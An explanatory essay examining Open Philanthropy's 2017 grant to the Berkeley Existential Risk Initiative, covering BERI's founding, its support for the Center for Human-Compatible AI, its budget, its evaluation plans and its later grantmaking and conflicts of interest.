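# Open Philanthropy's 2017 Grant to the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative

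## What was BERI when it applied for the grant?

In July 2017 the American grantmaker Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $403,890 to the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), a charity about five months old. BERI gave practical help to researchers who worked on existential risks, which are risks of human extinction or of permanent and drastic damage to humanity's prospects. The money was for BERI's own staff and for contractors who would help the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), a research center at the University of California, Berkeley. Most of the public information about the grant comes from Open Philanthropy's three-paragraph writeup, *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative*, and BERI's seven-page grant proposal.

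### The funder and the research center

Open Philanthropy "recommended" grants because it mostly advised others on how to give away their money. Most of its funds came from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, though the writeup does not name the donor for this grant. Open Philanthropy began as a partnership between Good Ventures and the charity evaluator GiveWell. According to GiveWell (2017), it became an independent organization in June 2017, a month before the BERI grant. When it changed its name to Coefficient Giving in November 2025, it said it had directed more than $4 billion since 2014 (Coefficient Giving, 2025). The grant to BERI is about 0.01% of that sum.

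CHAI was a much larger commitment. It opened in August 2016 under Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor of computer science and co-author of the standard textbook on AI. Open Philanthropy was its main funder from the start, with a grant of $5,555,550 over five years (*UC Berkeley Center for Human-Compatible AI 2016*, 2016). Seven other professors, at Berkeley, Cornell and the University of Michigan, joined Russell as co-investigators and collaborators. Open Philanthropy hoped that a well-funded center at a major university would draw more researchers into AI safety, the study of how to keep AI systems from doing harm, and establish the subject within computer science. The BERI grant was thus a second payment toward the same center's work, about a fourteenth the size of the first and made through a different organization.

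CHAI's research addresses a problem with how AI systems are usually built. A programmer writes down an objective and the system pursues it. But people leave out things they care about, so a capable system may reach the stated goal while harming something nobody thought to mention. Conn (2016), in *New Center for Human-Compatible AI*, described the aim of Russell's center as training systems to understand what people really want, whereas older designs rely only on their initial programming.

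One method on the center's early list of topics was inverse reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the programmer supplies a reward and the system learns whatever behavior earns it. In inverse reinforcement learning, the system observes how people behave, for instance in text or video, and infers what they are trying to achieve. This is difficult because people are inconsistent, their powers of reasoning are limited, and some of the things they value most, such as health, have no complete definition. The center's list included those problems too.

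BERI offered to take on work that centers doing this kind of research need done, such as running workshops, maintaining websites and writing software that wouldn't count toward a student's doctorate.

### Andrew Critch and his charity

BERI incorporated in February 2017. Despite its name, it is not part of UC Berkeley, and its usefulness to researchers there depended on being outside the university. Its founder, Andrew Critch, is a mathematician with a Berkeley doctorate. He had already helped start the Center for Applied Rationality, a nonprofit that teaches workshops on reasoning and decision-making. According to his online biography, he spent about a year as an algorithmic stock trader before becoming a research fellow in 2015 at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit that does mathematical research on AI safety.

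Early in 2017 MIRI announced, in a newsletter that the Future of Life Institute also posted, that Critch had begun a two-year stint at CHAI to help launch its research program. In its *March 2018 Newsletter* (2018), MIRI described this period as leave during which he had helped launch both CHAI and BERI, and congratulated him on becoming CHAI's first research scientist. According to Critch's own biography, he took that post in 2017. Either way, he was working at CHAI when BERI asked for money to help CHAI.

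Critch was also BERI's unpaid executive director. Working inside CHAI let him see what the center lacked, but his two roles also meant that CHAI's demand for BERI's services, and its satisfaction with them, came partly from within BERI. BERI's proposal described its executive director, without naming him, as a full-time AI safety researcher and did not mention where he did his research. MIRI had announced his position at CHAI months earlier, but someone who read only the proposal would think BERI and CHAI were more separate than they were.

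BERI hired people to help researchers. Researchers came to it with a gap they had noticed, and the two sides discussed whether BERI could fill it. Critch and BERI's advisers then weighed how much good the task would do and how "replaceable" BERI was, which presumably means whether somebody else would do the job anyway. If the task passed, BERI found a contractor or part-time employee to do it. BERI's mission covered all existential risks, but in 2017 it supported only people in AI safety, citing its leaders' experience in that area.

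One weakness of this design, visible in the proposal, was that every task had to pass a review by the executive director, who wanted to spend at most one day a week managing BERI. The charity hoped to hire a part-time deputy director to support him and possibly replace him later.

### The first $50,000

BERI's website was up by March 17, 2017, the date of the earliest archived copy that Timelines' *Timeline of Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative* lists. Four days later, BERI received $14,838.02 from its first backer, the Long-Term Future Fund. The fund had opened at the end of February as one of four that pooled donations from followers of effective altruism, a movement that looks for the ways of giving that do the most good. Nick Beckstead decided where the fund's money went.

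Critch had asked for $50,000. The fund paid an odd sum because it gave all the money it had at the time, as Beckstead explained in the Long-Term Future Fund's *March 2017* (2017), the public notice of the grant. The remaining $35,000 or so came from the EA Giving Group, a pool of private money whose giving Beckstead also managed, and from a personal donor-advised fund, which is a charitable account whose holder recommends where the money should go. The public knows very little about these two sources, and Beckstead did not state how they divided the remainder or whose personal account it was.

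Beckstead supported the grant partly because the basic idea made sense to him: a body independent of any university could help several research groups and move faster than a university can. He knew Critch and believed Critch could make it happen. He thought he could check in a year or two later and get a sense of how helpful BERI had been, and he liked to back people who wanted to try reasonable ideas when such a check was possible. The grant also seemed to him competitive with the alternatives.

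He added that he had not looked much into whether someone else would have funded BERI. He saw himself as a natural first funder for new ventures of this kind, and he expected that BERI's other potential supporters would otherwise spend their money fairly wisely. This is a defensible way to handle a small grant, since the time spent investigating could be worth more than the money saved. But it makes the fund's support weak evidence of BERI's merits. BERI was only weeks old and had no results to examine, so Beckstead was judging an idea and a man he knew. His confidence in Critch may have been well placed, but he gave no details that would let an outsider share it.

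Beckstead was also a program officer at Open Philanthropy, as he told an audience that year (Beckstead 2017, *EA Community Building*). So one of the people who had vouched for BERI in March worked for the organization that recommended more than eight times as much in July. It is not public whether he had any part in the July decision. Open Philanthropy named another staff member, Daniel Dewey, as the grant's investigator, and its writeup did not mention Beckstead or the March grant. The July grant came four months after the March one, well before Beckstead had planned to check whether BERI had been helpful.

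### BERI's staff and money

The proposal is undated, but BERI mentions in it a CHAI workshop held in early May, so it must have been written between then and July. Nobody worked for BERI full time at that point. It had a volunteer director, a part-time operations manager, a part-time IT consultant, and a few contractors who helped with event planning and internal business. The operations manager was about to be replaced, and BERI wanted money for a successor who would take over payroll, legal compliance, donations and onboarding paperwork.

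BERI put the money it had available at roughly $50,000, made up as follows:

- about $30,000 in unrestricted funds on hand;
- nearly $15,000 in pledges from donors;
- a $5,000 loan "to be paid back in 2017".

The last item is ambiguous. BERI may have borrowed the $5,000, in which case it would have to repay the money within months and its real resources were closer to $45,000, or it may have lent the money and been waiting for repayment. It is also unclear how this $50,000 relates to the $50,000 that Critch had raised in the spring. Some of the cash on hand was probably left over from that money, but BERI gave no figures in the proposal for what it had spent since then.

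The grant BERI requested from Open Philanthropy was about eight times everything the charity had, and more than thirteen times its cash. With $30,000 in the bank, BERI could promise contractors very little work, and it explained that it could not reasonably take them on without being able to promise at least a year.

### Two jobs for CHAI

BERI could cite two pieces of work it had done, both for CHAI. The first was at the center's first annual workshop, which Timelines' *Timeline of Center for Human-Compatible AI* dates to May 5 and 6, 2017. CHAI had arranged the event on short notice, and part of the work fell outside business hours, when university staff were not available to set things up, so BERI hired an event coordinator, Roxanne Heston.

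Gianna Kone, the Berkeley administrator who assisted Russell, wrote a testimonial that BERI printed in a footnote. She said Heston had been extremely helpful because "she was able to be there when nobody else could be". Kone added that under a lasting arrangement, a collaborator who knew Berkeley's contacts and policies could regularly cover the hours that the department's own staff did not. This forecast is sensible, and Kone was well placed to know where the gaps were, but it rests on one event.

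The other job was the upkeep of CHAI's website. Smitha Milli, who was about to begin a doctorate in computer science at Berkeley, had built the site and used to run it. BERI lent CHAI a web developer it already had under contract while the center tried to hire one of its own through the university. Milli reported that she or a colleague could now email the developer a request, which he usually finished the same day with almost no oversight. She wrote that she had been slower at the work and could now give more of her attention to AI safety.

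Her case illustrates what BERI was for. Milli was first author on *Should Robots be Obedient?*, a paper on when a machine that learns human preferences ought to follow orders, which she and three CHAI colleagues posted at the end of that May. Working on the website took her away from research that few people could do, when any competent web developer could look after the site. CHAI already knew this and was trying to hire a contractor, and BERI supplied somebody to do the work in the meantime.

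BERI chose these two jobs, and the people who vouched for them, for its own application, and it shortened Kone's remarks with an ellipsis, so the testimonials were unlikely to include complaints. They are still fairly good evidence that CHAI had small practical needs that the university was slow to meet, because Kone and Milli each describe one and how BERI met it. They are weaker evidence of how much this help was worth, because BERI gave no figures for the hours that Heston or the web developer had worked, what they had cost, or how much of CHAI's time they had saved. Neither job had much in common with the post that BERI now put at the top of its list for CHAI, a machine learning engineer, who would be harder to find than an event coordinator and whose work would be harder for BERI to judge.

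BERI wrote that most of its effort since February had gone into setting up the organization and discussing possible projects, and that it "does not yet have a robust track record", though its staff had substantial records elsewhere. It was also talking to other possible clients. The furthest along was the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research group that studied existential risk, with which BERI had a few small projects in development. Andrew Snyder-Beattie, the institute's director of research, supplied a third testimonial, though BERI had no finished work for him to assess. He wrote that he was excited to see BERI working with CHAI and hoped that Oxford might benefit too as BERI grew.

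## What did the $403,890 pay for?

BERI wanted enough money to operate for eighteen months. It estimated that its core operations would cost $162,490 over that time and contractors for CHAI would cost another $241,400. Open Philanthropy recommended the exact total, $403,890, so about 40% of the grant was for BERI itself and 60% was for people who would work with CHAI.

| Budget line | Eighteen months | Per month |
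|---|---|---|
| Core operations | $162,490 | about $9,000 |
| Contractors for CHAI | $241,400 | about $13,400 |
| Total award | $403,890 | about $22,400 |
| Stretch request, outside the award | $245,810 | about $13,700 |

BERI apparently did not subtract the roughly $50,000 it already had. At the new rate of spending, that money would have lasted a little over two months.

The proposal contains only these totals. BERI put the details in a separate spreadsheet, with alternatives for shorter and longer periods. Open Philanthropy listed a document called "BERI Budget for CHAI Collaboration, 2017" beside the proposal. The totals alone do not show the cost of any one post, or whether "core operations" included expenses such as rent and insurance as well as pay.

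BERI wanted 67 cents for its own operations for every dollar it planned to spend on CHAI's contractors. That would be a high price for administration if CHAI were the only client, but BERI also expected to support the Future of Humanity Institute within the year, and Open Philanthropy accepted that the core staff might come to serve other "clients". Some of the 40% for operations was therefore an investment in a service that other research groups could use later.

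### The stretch request

BERI asked for the $403,890 outright and "possibly" a further $245,810 to expand its activities. Open Philanthropy did not mention the second request in its writeup, so its reasons for not including that money in the grant are unknown.

The extra money would have slightly more than doubled the budget for contractors. BERI thought it could fairly easily find more work for many of the people it hired for CHAI, partly at CHAI and partly with other researchers it knew. Eventually it hoped to have enough contractors to give researchers whatever help they needed. It mentioned booking travel, putting snacks in the office, setting up ergonomic workspaces and giving grants to bring in visiting researchers. It might also pay for workshops, courses or conferences where researchers could improve their mathematics and computer science. BERI modeled this on the way a company offers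 its staff amenities to make them more productive or to reward them.

Core operations would have made up only 25% of the larger budget, so it looked more efficient. But the same small core staff would have had to manage twice as much contract work, and BERI did not name a specific project that was waiting for the money. BERI called hiring for CHAI its "top priority".

### BERI's own staff

The core budget was for a part-time deputy director, a part-time operations manager, and a contractor to write and edit. These roles and any other expenses BERI counted as core operations would cost about $108,000 a year in total.

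The deputy was meant to relieve Critch, the director, who hoped to give BERI no more than a day a week. That seems like too little time for a charity that was about to recruit for six new kinds of work, try out several people for each and decide which requests to accept, though it might have been enough for one with a few contractors. BERI did not explain whether the deputy could approve requests, which would have reduced Critch's workload the most.

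The new operations manager would take over the current one's duties. The writer would look after BERI's website, correspondence, records and internal policies, and help write grant proposals.

### Six roles for CHAI

BERI listed six contract roles to support CHAI, roughly in order of priority:

1. A machine learning engineer would prepare CHAI's software for public release, reproduce published AI results in a form CHAI could use, turn theoretical algorithms into working programs, and measure how well different algorithms performed.
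2. A special projects contractor would take on odd jobs, such as researching design firms or finding ergonomic office equipment.
3. An event coordinator, based in the San Francisco Bay Area, would find venues, manage registration and handle practical matters on the day.
4. A typesetter would format papers in LaTeX, the system in which most computer scientists write them, and fix clashes between its add-on packages.
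5. A Python developer would review researchers' code and sort out conflicts between the software packages it relied on.
6. An illustrator would draw clear, attractive graphics for papers and talks.

A typesetter or event coordinator handles a chore for a researcher, who can easily see whether it is done. The engineer would work on the research itself, where mistakes are harder to detect. If an algorithm performs badly in a test, for example, the idea may be wrong or the engineer's code may have a bug, and someone at CHAI would have to spend time finding out which.

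BERI justified hiring outsiders by arguing that many of these tasks do little for a young academic, who advances mainly by writing papers. A contractor who hoped to work in industry could be proud of the same job, because companies value finished products. This argument is convincing for cleaning up software for release, but less so for implementing and comparing algorithms, since the results often go into papers and a student might want to do that work.

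The budget for all six roles came to about $161,000 a year, which is little for six people working long hours. Open Philanthropy later recommended $250,000 solely for machine learning engineers to work with CHAI, more than the entire CHAI budget in the 2017 proposal. BERI probably expected most of the contractors to work occasionally, as its event coordinator had done for CHAI's workshop.

The list did not include a web developer, although BERI was lending one to CHAI at the time. CHAI was trying to hire its own, so BERI may have expected that job to end.

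### The virtual assistant

BERI wanted the engineers to work with CHAI on "AI virtual assistant software" and related research. Open Philanthropy did not mention the assistant in its writeup, though it gave research engineers and software developers as examples of people BERI might hire.

The idea probably came from CHAI. In *Provably Beneficial AI*, the slides for a talk that January, Russell (2017) acknowledged that it is hard to work on controlling artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's. He suggested that researchers work on something simpler, and his first example was an intelligent personal assistant. He did not mention BERI.

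An assistant is a good small-scale test of the center's theory. Russell described a game in which a robot's sole aim is to satisfy a human's values, but only the human knows what they are. In the best solutions, the robot has an incentive to ask questions before it acts, and the human has an incentive to teach it.

Suppose a woman tells her assistant to book the cheapest flight to Chicago, but doesn't mention that she hates getting up at four in the morning. An assistant that treats the instruction as its complete objective will book the dawn flight if it costs a dollar less. One that treats it as evidence about what she wants may check with her first, or learn from the early flights she has turned down before. A mistake here means only that somebody loses a night's sleep, so researchers can let the system make some. Russell also thought there were strong economic incentives to solve the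 problem for systems much less intelligent than people.

BERI's plan was far less developed than this theory. It gave no design, schedule or budget for the assistant, and none of the six job descriptions mentions it. Turning theoretical algorithms into working programs could have been part of building the assistant, but also of many other projects. BERI's staff reviewed Open Philanthropy's writeup before publication, and it still did not mention the assistant. The grant therefore looks more like money for engineers whom CHAI could use as it saw fit than a commission for a particular product.

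### From a request to a contract

A doctoral student at CHAI might work out an algorithm on paper and want someone to program it. Under the procedure BERI described, Critch would first give the request his usual review for impact and "replaceability". He might ask how much a working program would help the research, and whether the student or somebody else at Berkeley would write it anyway.

If Critch approved, BERI would look for an engineer and start that person on a small trial project, which typically lasted two months. BERI wanted capable, reliable and communicative people, and it thought it might have to try a few for each role. It would offer a larger project, one that required a lot of training or much of the researchers' time, only after a successful trial.

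Hiring this way limits the damage from a bad choice, but it can be slow. If BERI tried three engineers one after another and kept the third, the search would take six months, a third of the grant period. BERI could shorten this by trying several people at once, but then CHAI would have to supply several small projects and review all the results. BERI had budgeted for several trial periods per role, so it expected to spend some of the grant on people it would not keep.

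Work would go faster once a contractor was in place. Smitha Milli and her colleagues at CHAI could already send website requests straight to BERI's developer, which suggests that Critch reviewed new lines of work but researchers did not need his permission for every small change.

### Freedom to move the money

BERI was fairly confident in its total figures but did not intend to stick to an amount for each role. It planned to shift money within each collaboration's budget to whichever roles proved most valuable. If CHAI needed engineers but no illustrator, for instance, BERI could spend the illustrator's share on engineering.

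This freedom was sensible, since researchers' requests to BERI were sporadic and hard to predict. It also makes the list of six roles a poor guide to what the grant eventually bought. BERI claimed the freedom only within a collaboration, and did not propose to move CHAI's money to its own staff or to Oxford. Open Philanthropy listed no conditions on such transfers in its writeup.

BERI wanted at least eighteen months of funding secured in advance because it needed to guarantee contractors at least a year of work, and ideally wanted to promise its core staff one to two years of pay. It also found it hard to justify putting staff time into projects it might not have the money to finish.

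BERI did not explain how it chose eighteen months, but the figure fits its hiring policy. After a two-month trial, a successful contractor could count on up to sixteen more months of work. Even if BERI took six months to find the right person, it would have a year of funding left, just enough to keep its promise.

### What BERI promised to measure

BERI did not set targets for the grant. It argued that it was too new to predict its results, and that part of its purpose was to respond to needs as they came up. It mainly expected the researchers it helped to feel satisfied and supported. BERI considered their satisfaction "a useful proxy for success" to the extent that it had chosen the right people to help.

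BERI cared about researchers' satisfaction partly for its own sake. It hoped inexpensive help would make researchers feel that somebody believed in their work, and that this would motivate them. But satisfaction is an easy test to pass, because researchers who get help at little or no cost to themselves will tend to be pleased with it, even if the same money could have done more good elsewhere.

The charity planned to keep a record of:

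- the requests it received;
- its reasons for accepting or refusing them;
- how satisfied researchers were, along with other measures it would work out with them, such as hours saved or interruptions prevented;
- the hours its contractors worked.

Two of these could have given a much better test than satisfaction. Estimates of the hours saved would have let a funder work out what BERI's help cost per hour. For example, if researchers had reported that BERI saved them 4,000 hours over the eighteen months, each hour saved would have cost about $100. That figure is useful for judging the work of a typesetter or a web developer, but less so for a machine learning engineer, who might write programs that CHAI would otherwise have gone without, and so save nobody any time.

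Critch was judging requests from CHAI, where he worked, so a record of which ones he refused and why would also have been valuable. It would have been some evidence that he held his colleagues to the same standard as everyone else.

BERI planned to share all this information confidentially with its funders rather than post it on its website, and gave no reason. Researchers may speak more frankly in private, and few would want the public to read why a charity had refused to help them, but BERI could have published totals, such as the number of requests or the hours worked, without raising either concern. It offered to track other measures if funders wanted them, as long as collecting them did not take too much of the researchers' time.

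## Why did Open Philanthropy fund BERI, and were the reasons good?

Open Philanthropy funded BERI because it thought universities had trouble buying the kind of help BERI offered. It was probably right, and a small outside charity was a sensible way around the problem. But it published no estimate of how much the help would be worth to CHAI, so its reasons support trying BERI more strongly than they support spending $403,890 on it.

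### The argument in the writeup

Open Philanthropy gave its reasons in two sentences, which amount to this argument:

1. Academic institutions often find it difficult to spend money flexibly on technical, administrative and other support services.
2. BERI can provide CHAI with these services.
3. BERI may later be able to help other academic institutions in the same way.
4. So BERI is worth funding.

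Open Philanthropy worded its reasons cautiously. It called the first premise its "impression" and the third "plausible", and it saw BERI as valuable "insofar as" BERI could provide CHAI with these services. It did not claim that BERI was well run or would reduce existential risk in any other way.

The conclusion also depends on an assumption Open Philanthropy didn't state, that the services would help CHAI's research enough to justify their price. A service may be hard for a university to buy and still not be worth much. Open Philanthropy had already committed more than $5.5 million to CHAI, so it presumably thought speeding up the center's research was valuable, but it still needed some idea of how much BERI would speed it up.

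Daniel Dewey, the grant's investigator, reviewed the page but did not write it. BERI's staff also reviewed it before publication. This was routine, since Open Philanthropy gave the universities it funded the same chance. Such reviews help catch factual errors, but a page that the recipient reads in advance is unlikely to include frank doubts about them.

Timelines dates the page to December 15, 2017, five months after the award. By then BERI had been making its own grants for almost three months, but the page has no news from that period. Its examples of BERI's past work are the website and the workshop from the proposal, and it still lists research engineers as people BERI "may" hire. Perhaps somebody drafted the page in the summer and it waited for approval. Whatever the reason, the page doesn't reliably show what Open Philanthropy knew about BERI by December.

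### How hard is it for a university to spend money?

Open Philanthropy gave no evidence for its impression of universities, but Dewey had some experience to draw on. In the early 2010s he was a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which struggled with the university's administration for years. *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024) describes one small grant that took 308 emails to get into the institute's account, even though both the funder and the university had already approved it.

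Hiring was no easier. Dismissing anyone was practically impossible, so the institute hired people on two- or three-year contracts and offered extensions to perhaps 30% of them. BERI expected to know within two months whether a contractor was any good. Another Oxford group, the Global Priorities Institute, reportedly needed the money for a researcher's entire four- or five-year contract before it could hire. If such a post cost $100,000 a year, the group would have to set aside up to $500,000 in advance.

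These examples mostly concern researchers at one British university, and some of the worst trouble came after 2017. Sandberg had worked at the institute and warned that his history was not impartial. He admitted that the institute had neglected its relations with the philosophy faculty and had made serious mistakes in communicating with the rest of the university. Some of the obstruction may therefore have come from the institute's bad relationship with the university, a problem that a group elsewhere could avoid.

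Sawyer Bernath, who was running BERI by 2022, gave examples closer to the services in the grant. In a forum post, *Should there be a BERI for animal welfare or global poverty?* (2022), Bernath mentioned hiring a research assistant for a month at two days' notice, paying for monthly software subscriptions, paying contractors in other countries, and buying from suppliers a university does not support. The examples are believable, but Bernath was describing BERI's own service and did not say which universities had made these things difficult or how long they took.

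If universities in general are this inflexible, researchers in every field should want something like BERI, yet Bernath had to ask in the post whether those working on global poverty or animal welfare would benefit from it. Most research groups manage without such a charity. This may only mean that few have a donor willing to pay for one, but it suggests that researchers can often live with the inconvenience.

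There is much less evidence about Berkeley itself. Open Philanthropy did not cite any Berkeley rule on hiring contractors or buying services. CHAI had difficulty with its workshop because of a lack of staff after hours, more than because of any spending rule. CHAI was also trying to hire its own web developer through the university, so that route was evidently open, if slow. The testimonials support the claim that Berkeley made some things difficult, but not that it made them impossible.

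BERI claimed three advantages over a university: it could try out contractors with little paperwork, decide quickly, and spend money on almost anything a researcher needed. It attributed the first two to its small size, so it could lose them if it grew to serve other institutions, as was hoped. A larger BERI would need more rules and more people to approve things.

Open Philanthropy did not repeat BERI's argument that engineering work does little for an academic's career. That argument would hold even at a university that let its researchers spend money freely, but it is only a reason for someone other than a student to do the work. CHAI could have employed an engineer itself, so the case for using an outside charity still depends on how difficult Berkeley would have made it to hire one.

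### A charity with almost no record

BERI admitted that it had few accomplishments. Nick Beckstead had backed it in March as an untested idea, and by July it had done only the two small jobs for CHAI since then.

The best reply is that no new charity can have a track record until somebody funds it. If BERI's contractors turned out to be useless, CHAI could also stop using them and Open Philanthropy could decline to renew the grant, having lost at most $403,890. A funder that makes many grants can afford some failures of this size, and if BERI worked, other research groups might benefit for years.

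This is a good argument for a trial, but Open Philanthropy could have run a smaller one. BERI had prepared budgets for shorter periods, and it tried out its own contractors before committing to them. Open Philanthropy paid for the full eighteen months BERI wanted. BERI's wish to promise contractors a year of work makes sense for a machine learning engineer, who would have to turn down other jobs, but less for an illustrator or an event coordinator. Open Philanthropy might have paid for the core staff and the engineer first, and added the other roles once BERI had shown that CHAI used them.

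### Did CHAI need more money?

In December 2017, the month Open Philanthropy's page appeared, CHAI was reportedly not looking for more funding. A year later it reportedly had enough money, including grants it had yet to receive, to cover about two years of expenses. It seems odd to give another $241,400 to benefit a center that already had enough.

But this is what one would expect if Open Philanthropy was right. A center that cannot easily use its money to hire engineers and web developers will have money left over and still lack those staff. The Future of Humanity Institute is an extreme example. In 2018 Open Philanthropy recommended awarding it up to £13.4 million over three years, with part of the total conditional on successful hiring. Sandberg reported that a large part of the money was never spent, because the philosophy faculty had limited capacity to process hires and later froze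 hiring.

CHAI's healthy finances do not prove that it had the same trouble. It may have had enough money because its funders had been generous, or because it was still looking for good students. By December it was also entitled to BERI's help under the July grant, which would have reduced what it needed from others. Open Philanthropy could have distinguished between these explanations by asking what CHAI had tried and failed to buy, but it did not report doing so.

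If CHAI had spare money, it might also have paid BERI itself. That would have been a better test of what the services were worth, since CHAI would have had to give up something else to get them. But a contract between Berkeley and BERI would have been a university purchase, with whatever delays that involved, and the purpose of the grant was to avoid those delays.

### Paying Berkeley directly

Open Philanthropy could have sent the money to UC Berkeley, as it had when it launched CHAI. It clearly thought the university was able to spend money, since it continued to fund CHAI there afterwards. It later recommended $200,000 over two years to the university for CHAI's graduate students and postdoctoral researchers, and it renewed its main support for the center with almost $12 million over five years.

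Open Philanthropy seems to have divided the work between the university and BERI. Universities routinely employ students and postdocs and have procedures for it, but a software engineer on a two-month trial is a more unusual hire for them. When Open Philanthropy later wanted to pay for machine learning engineers to work with CHAI, it gave the $250,000 to BERI. Dewey investigated both that grant and the $200,000 grant to the university for students and postdocs, so the same person chose a different recipient for each purpose. This is fairly good evidence that Open Philanthropy believed its own argument and acted on it consistently.

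It is weaker evidence that the argument was correct. In 2023 Open Philanthropy still described BERI's services as "difficult or impossible to obtain through normal university channels", but a funder repeating its own view is not independent support for it. Open Philanthropy never published a comparison of the cost and time of hiring the same engineer through each route. BERI's core operations accounted for 40% of the 2017 grant, so the time saved would have had to be worth a lot to justify that spending.

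### Critch's two posts

Critch, BERI's director, also worked at CHAI. He was there full time from 2017 to 2021, according to *Andrew Critch*, his profile on the website of the Foresight Institute, a technology nonprofit. Open Philanthropy did not mention his work at CHAI in its writeup.

As a volunteer, Critch drew no salary from the money for core staff, but he could still benefit if an engineer worked on his research or if the center's gratitude made his job there more pleasant. He would also have to decide on requests from his colleagues, including Stuart Russell. Because Russell headed his research group, it would be hard for Critch to tell him that a project wasn't worth an engineer's time.

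The arrangement had some advantages. Critch could see what CHAI lacked and would soon hear if a contractor was doing bad work. The grant was meant to help CHAI, so spending the money on CHAI was not a misuse. The more realistic danger was that BERI would approve help of little value because friends had asked for it, or would favor CHAI over other groups that could have made better use of BERI's core staff. There is no public record of how often BERI's advisers disagreed with Critch about requests.

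BERI's bylaws now include a conflict of interest policy, which BERI publishes on its *Transparency* page along with tax filings that list staff and board members' pay. The page does not show whether BERI had the policy in July 2017 or how the policy would have applied to a request from CHAI. Nobody appears to have publicly accused Critch of misusing the grant.

Open Philanthropy very likely knew about both posts, since it was CHAI's main funder and MIRI had announced Critch's move there. It may have considered the overlap an advantage. It could easily have explained this in a sentence and named someone other than Critch who would review CHAI's requests.

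### What Open Philanthropy left out

Besides Critch's position, Open Philanthropy left out most of what a reader would need to judge the grant. It did not estimate how much of the researchers' time BERI would save, forecast whom BERI would hire, or say how to judge later whether the grant had succeeded. It also did not explain why it funded BERI's main request in full.

Open Philanthropy's other grant pages from around this time were often just as short. Longterm Wiki's *Blue Ribbon Study Panel on Biodefense* reproduces Open Philanthropy's two-sentence explanation of a $500,000 grant from January 2017. Open Philanthropy described a gift of about $430,000 to Oxford, for Allan Dafoe's research on the global politics of AI, without any forecast or measure of success. Even the $12 million renewal for CHAI got only a few lines. The BERI page is fairly informative by comparison, because it at least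 contains an argument that one can disagree with.

The page's brevity therefore does not suggest that Open Philanthropy took unusually little care over BERI. Open Philanthropy's staff may have written down estimates and forecasts that they did not publish. But the comparison makes the BERI page look slightly better than it should. The biodefense grant topped up an earlier one, the CHAI grant was a renewal, and Open Philanthropy had already supported Dafoe's work when he was at Yale. BERI was a new organization receiving its first Open Philanthropy grant, so readers had no earlier page to check for the missing reasons.

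A useful forecast would not have taken much space either. For instance, Open Philanthropy could have written that it expected BERI to have a machine learning engineer working regularly with CHAI by July 2018, and that at the end of the grant it would ask CHAI's researchers whether they would pay for the engineer themselves.

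## What became of BERI and its work for CHAI?

By early 2024, BERI was working with 37 university groups. It is much harder to say what it did for CHAI with the $403,890. Open Philanthropy's pages on its grants to BERI do not name anyone BERI hired for CHAI, or anything those people built. Within six months of the award, BERI had also become a funder, with far more money than Open Philanthropy had given it.

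### BERI starts giving money away

On September 25, 2017, BERI announced a grants program and its first two grants, $100,000 each to MIRI and the Future of Life Institute. The two grants totaled four times what BERI had when it applied to Open Philanthropy. BERI set up the program to distribute donations from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, so the money probably came from him. In December Tallinn gave the program about $5 million, roughly twelve times the Open Philanthropy grant.

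The grants that Timelines lists between September 2017 and March 2018 total $1,375,000. The Center for Applied Rationality received $1 million, including $800,000 to help it buy a permanent venue and $100,000 for a new version of the discussion site LessWrong. MIRI received $200,000. Critch had helped start the Center for Applied Rationality and had worked for MIRI, so about 87% of the money went to organizations he had been part of. Few groups worked on existential risk in 2017, and Tallinn may have wanted to support these two anyway. Still, Critch now had the same kind of conflict of interest as he had at CHAI, with much more money involved.

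In October Critch wrote on BERI's blog about growth, ethics and oversight, and referred readers to his two earlier essays on "deserving trust". He had explained the idea with Newcomb's problem, a thought experiment in which an accurate predictor puts money in a box only if it expects you to choose in a certain way. In one version the box is transparent, so you can see that the predictor has trusted you before you choose. A charity is in a similar position when it has its donors' money in the bank. Critch wrote that he wanted to know for himself that his work deserved the trust others had placed in it, whatever the effect on his reputation. This is an admirable standard, but outsiders can't check whether he met it.

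In January 2018 BERI's founders incorporated a separate body, the BERI Support Fund, which was supposed to add oversight of the grants. Issa Rice, who compiled the timeline, wrote "how?" next to that claim. In April BERI announced the Bay Area X-risk Community Initiative, which Anna Salamon of the Center for Applied Rationality would manage as a volunteer. The announcement included no specific plans for the initiative. BERI later discontinued both the fund and the initiative.

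BERI's new wealth makes it harder to judge what Open Philanthropy's money achieved. In December 2017 BERI also received two unrestricted gifts of $100,000, one from an anonymous donor and one from the Casey and Family Foundation. These would have covered its eighteen-month budget for core operations. Open Philanthropy could not have counted on them in July, and its grant may have encouraged other donors. But Open Philanthropy's core support probably made the most difference in the first few months, before BERI could have paid its staff from other sources.

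The grants program also required staff time. BERI now had millions of dollars to give away, and it is unclear how the core staff funded by Open Philanthropy divided their time.

### Back to the universities

In 2019 BERI decided to stop distributing Tallinn's money. Critch was to oversee the handover and would probably keep advising on Tallinn's giving. BERI reportedly made another $1.6 million in grants in the year to November 2019, including $600,000 to MIRI. Much of the work then passed to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which started with about $2 million that Tallinn had originally given to BERI.

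The handover separated the two jobs, but the same people were initially involved in both, because the new fund's first advisers were the members of BERI's board. BERI had also received more than $1.6 million from the fund by July 2022.

BERI ended up doing roughly the work it had described in its proposal. Sawyer Bernath took over from Critch in 2020, and that January Open Philanthropy recommended $150,000 in general support to help BERI find new groups to work with. Claire Zabel investigated this grant, so a second Open Philanthropy staff member had now looked at BERI and thought it worth expanding.

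Open Philanthropy hoped in 2017 that BERI would come to serve other institutions, and it did. By January 2022, BERI had 14 university collaborations. That June, Open Philanthropy recommended $40,000 to BERI for a project at New York University, where Samuel Bowman planned to build a dataset and methods for research on aligning language models (getting them to act as people intend).

By July 2022 BERI had received roughly $17 million, including more than $7 million from Tallinn and more than $3.3 million from Open Philanthropy. The 2017 grant was about an eighth of Open Philanthropy's total.

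### Whom did BERI hire for CHAI?

BERI almost certainly hired technical staff for CHAI at some point. In November 2019 Open Philanthropy recommended money for BERI's "continued work" with the center, including a year of support for machine learning researchers hired by BERI. But Open Philanthropy did not say who they were, when the first started, or whether the 2017 grant had paid for any of them.

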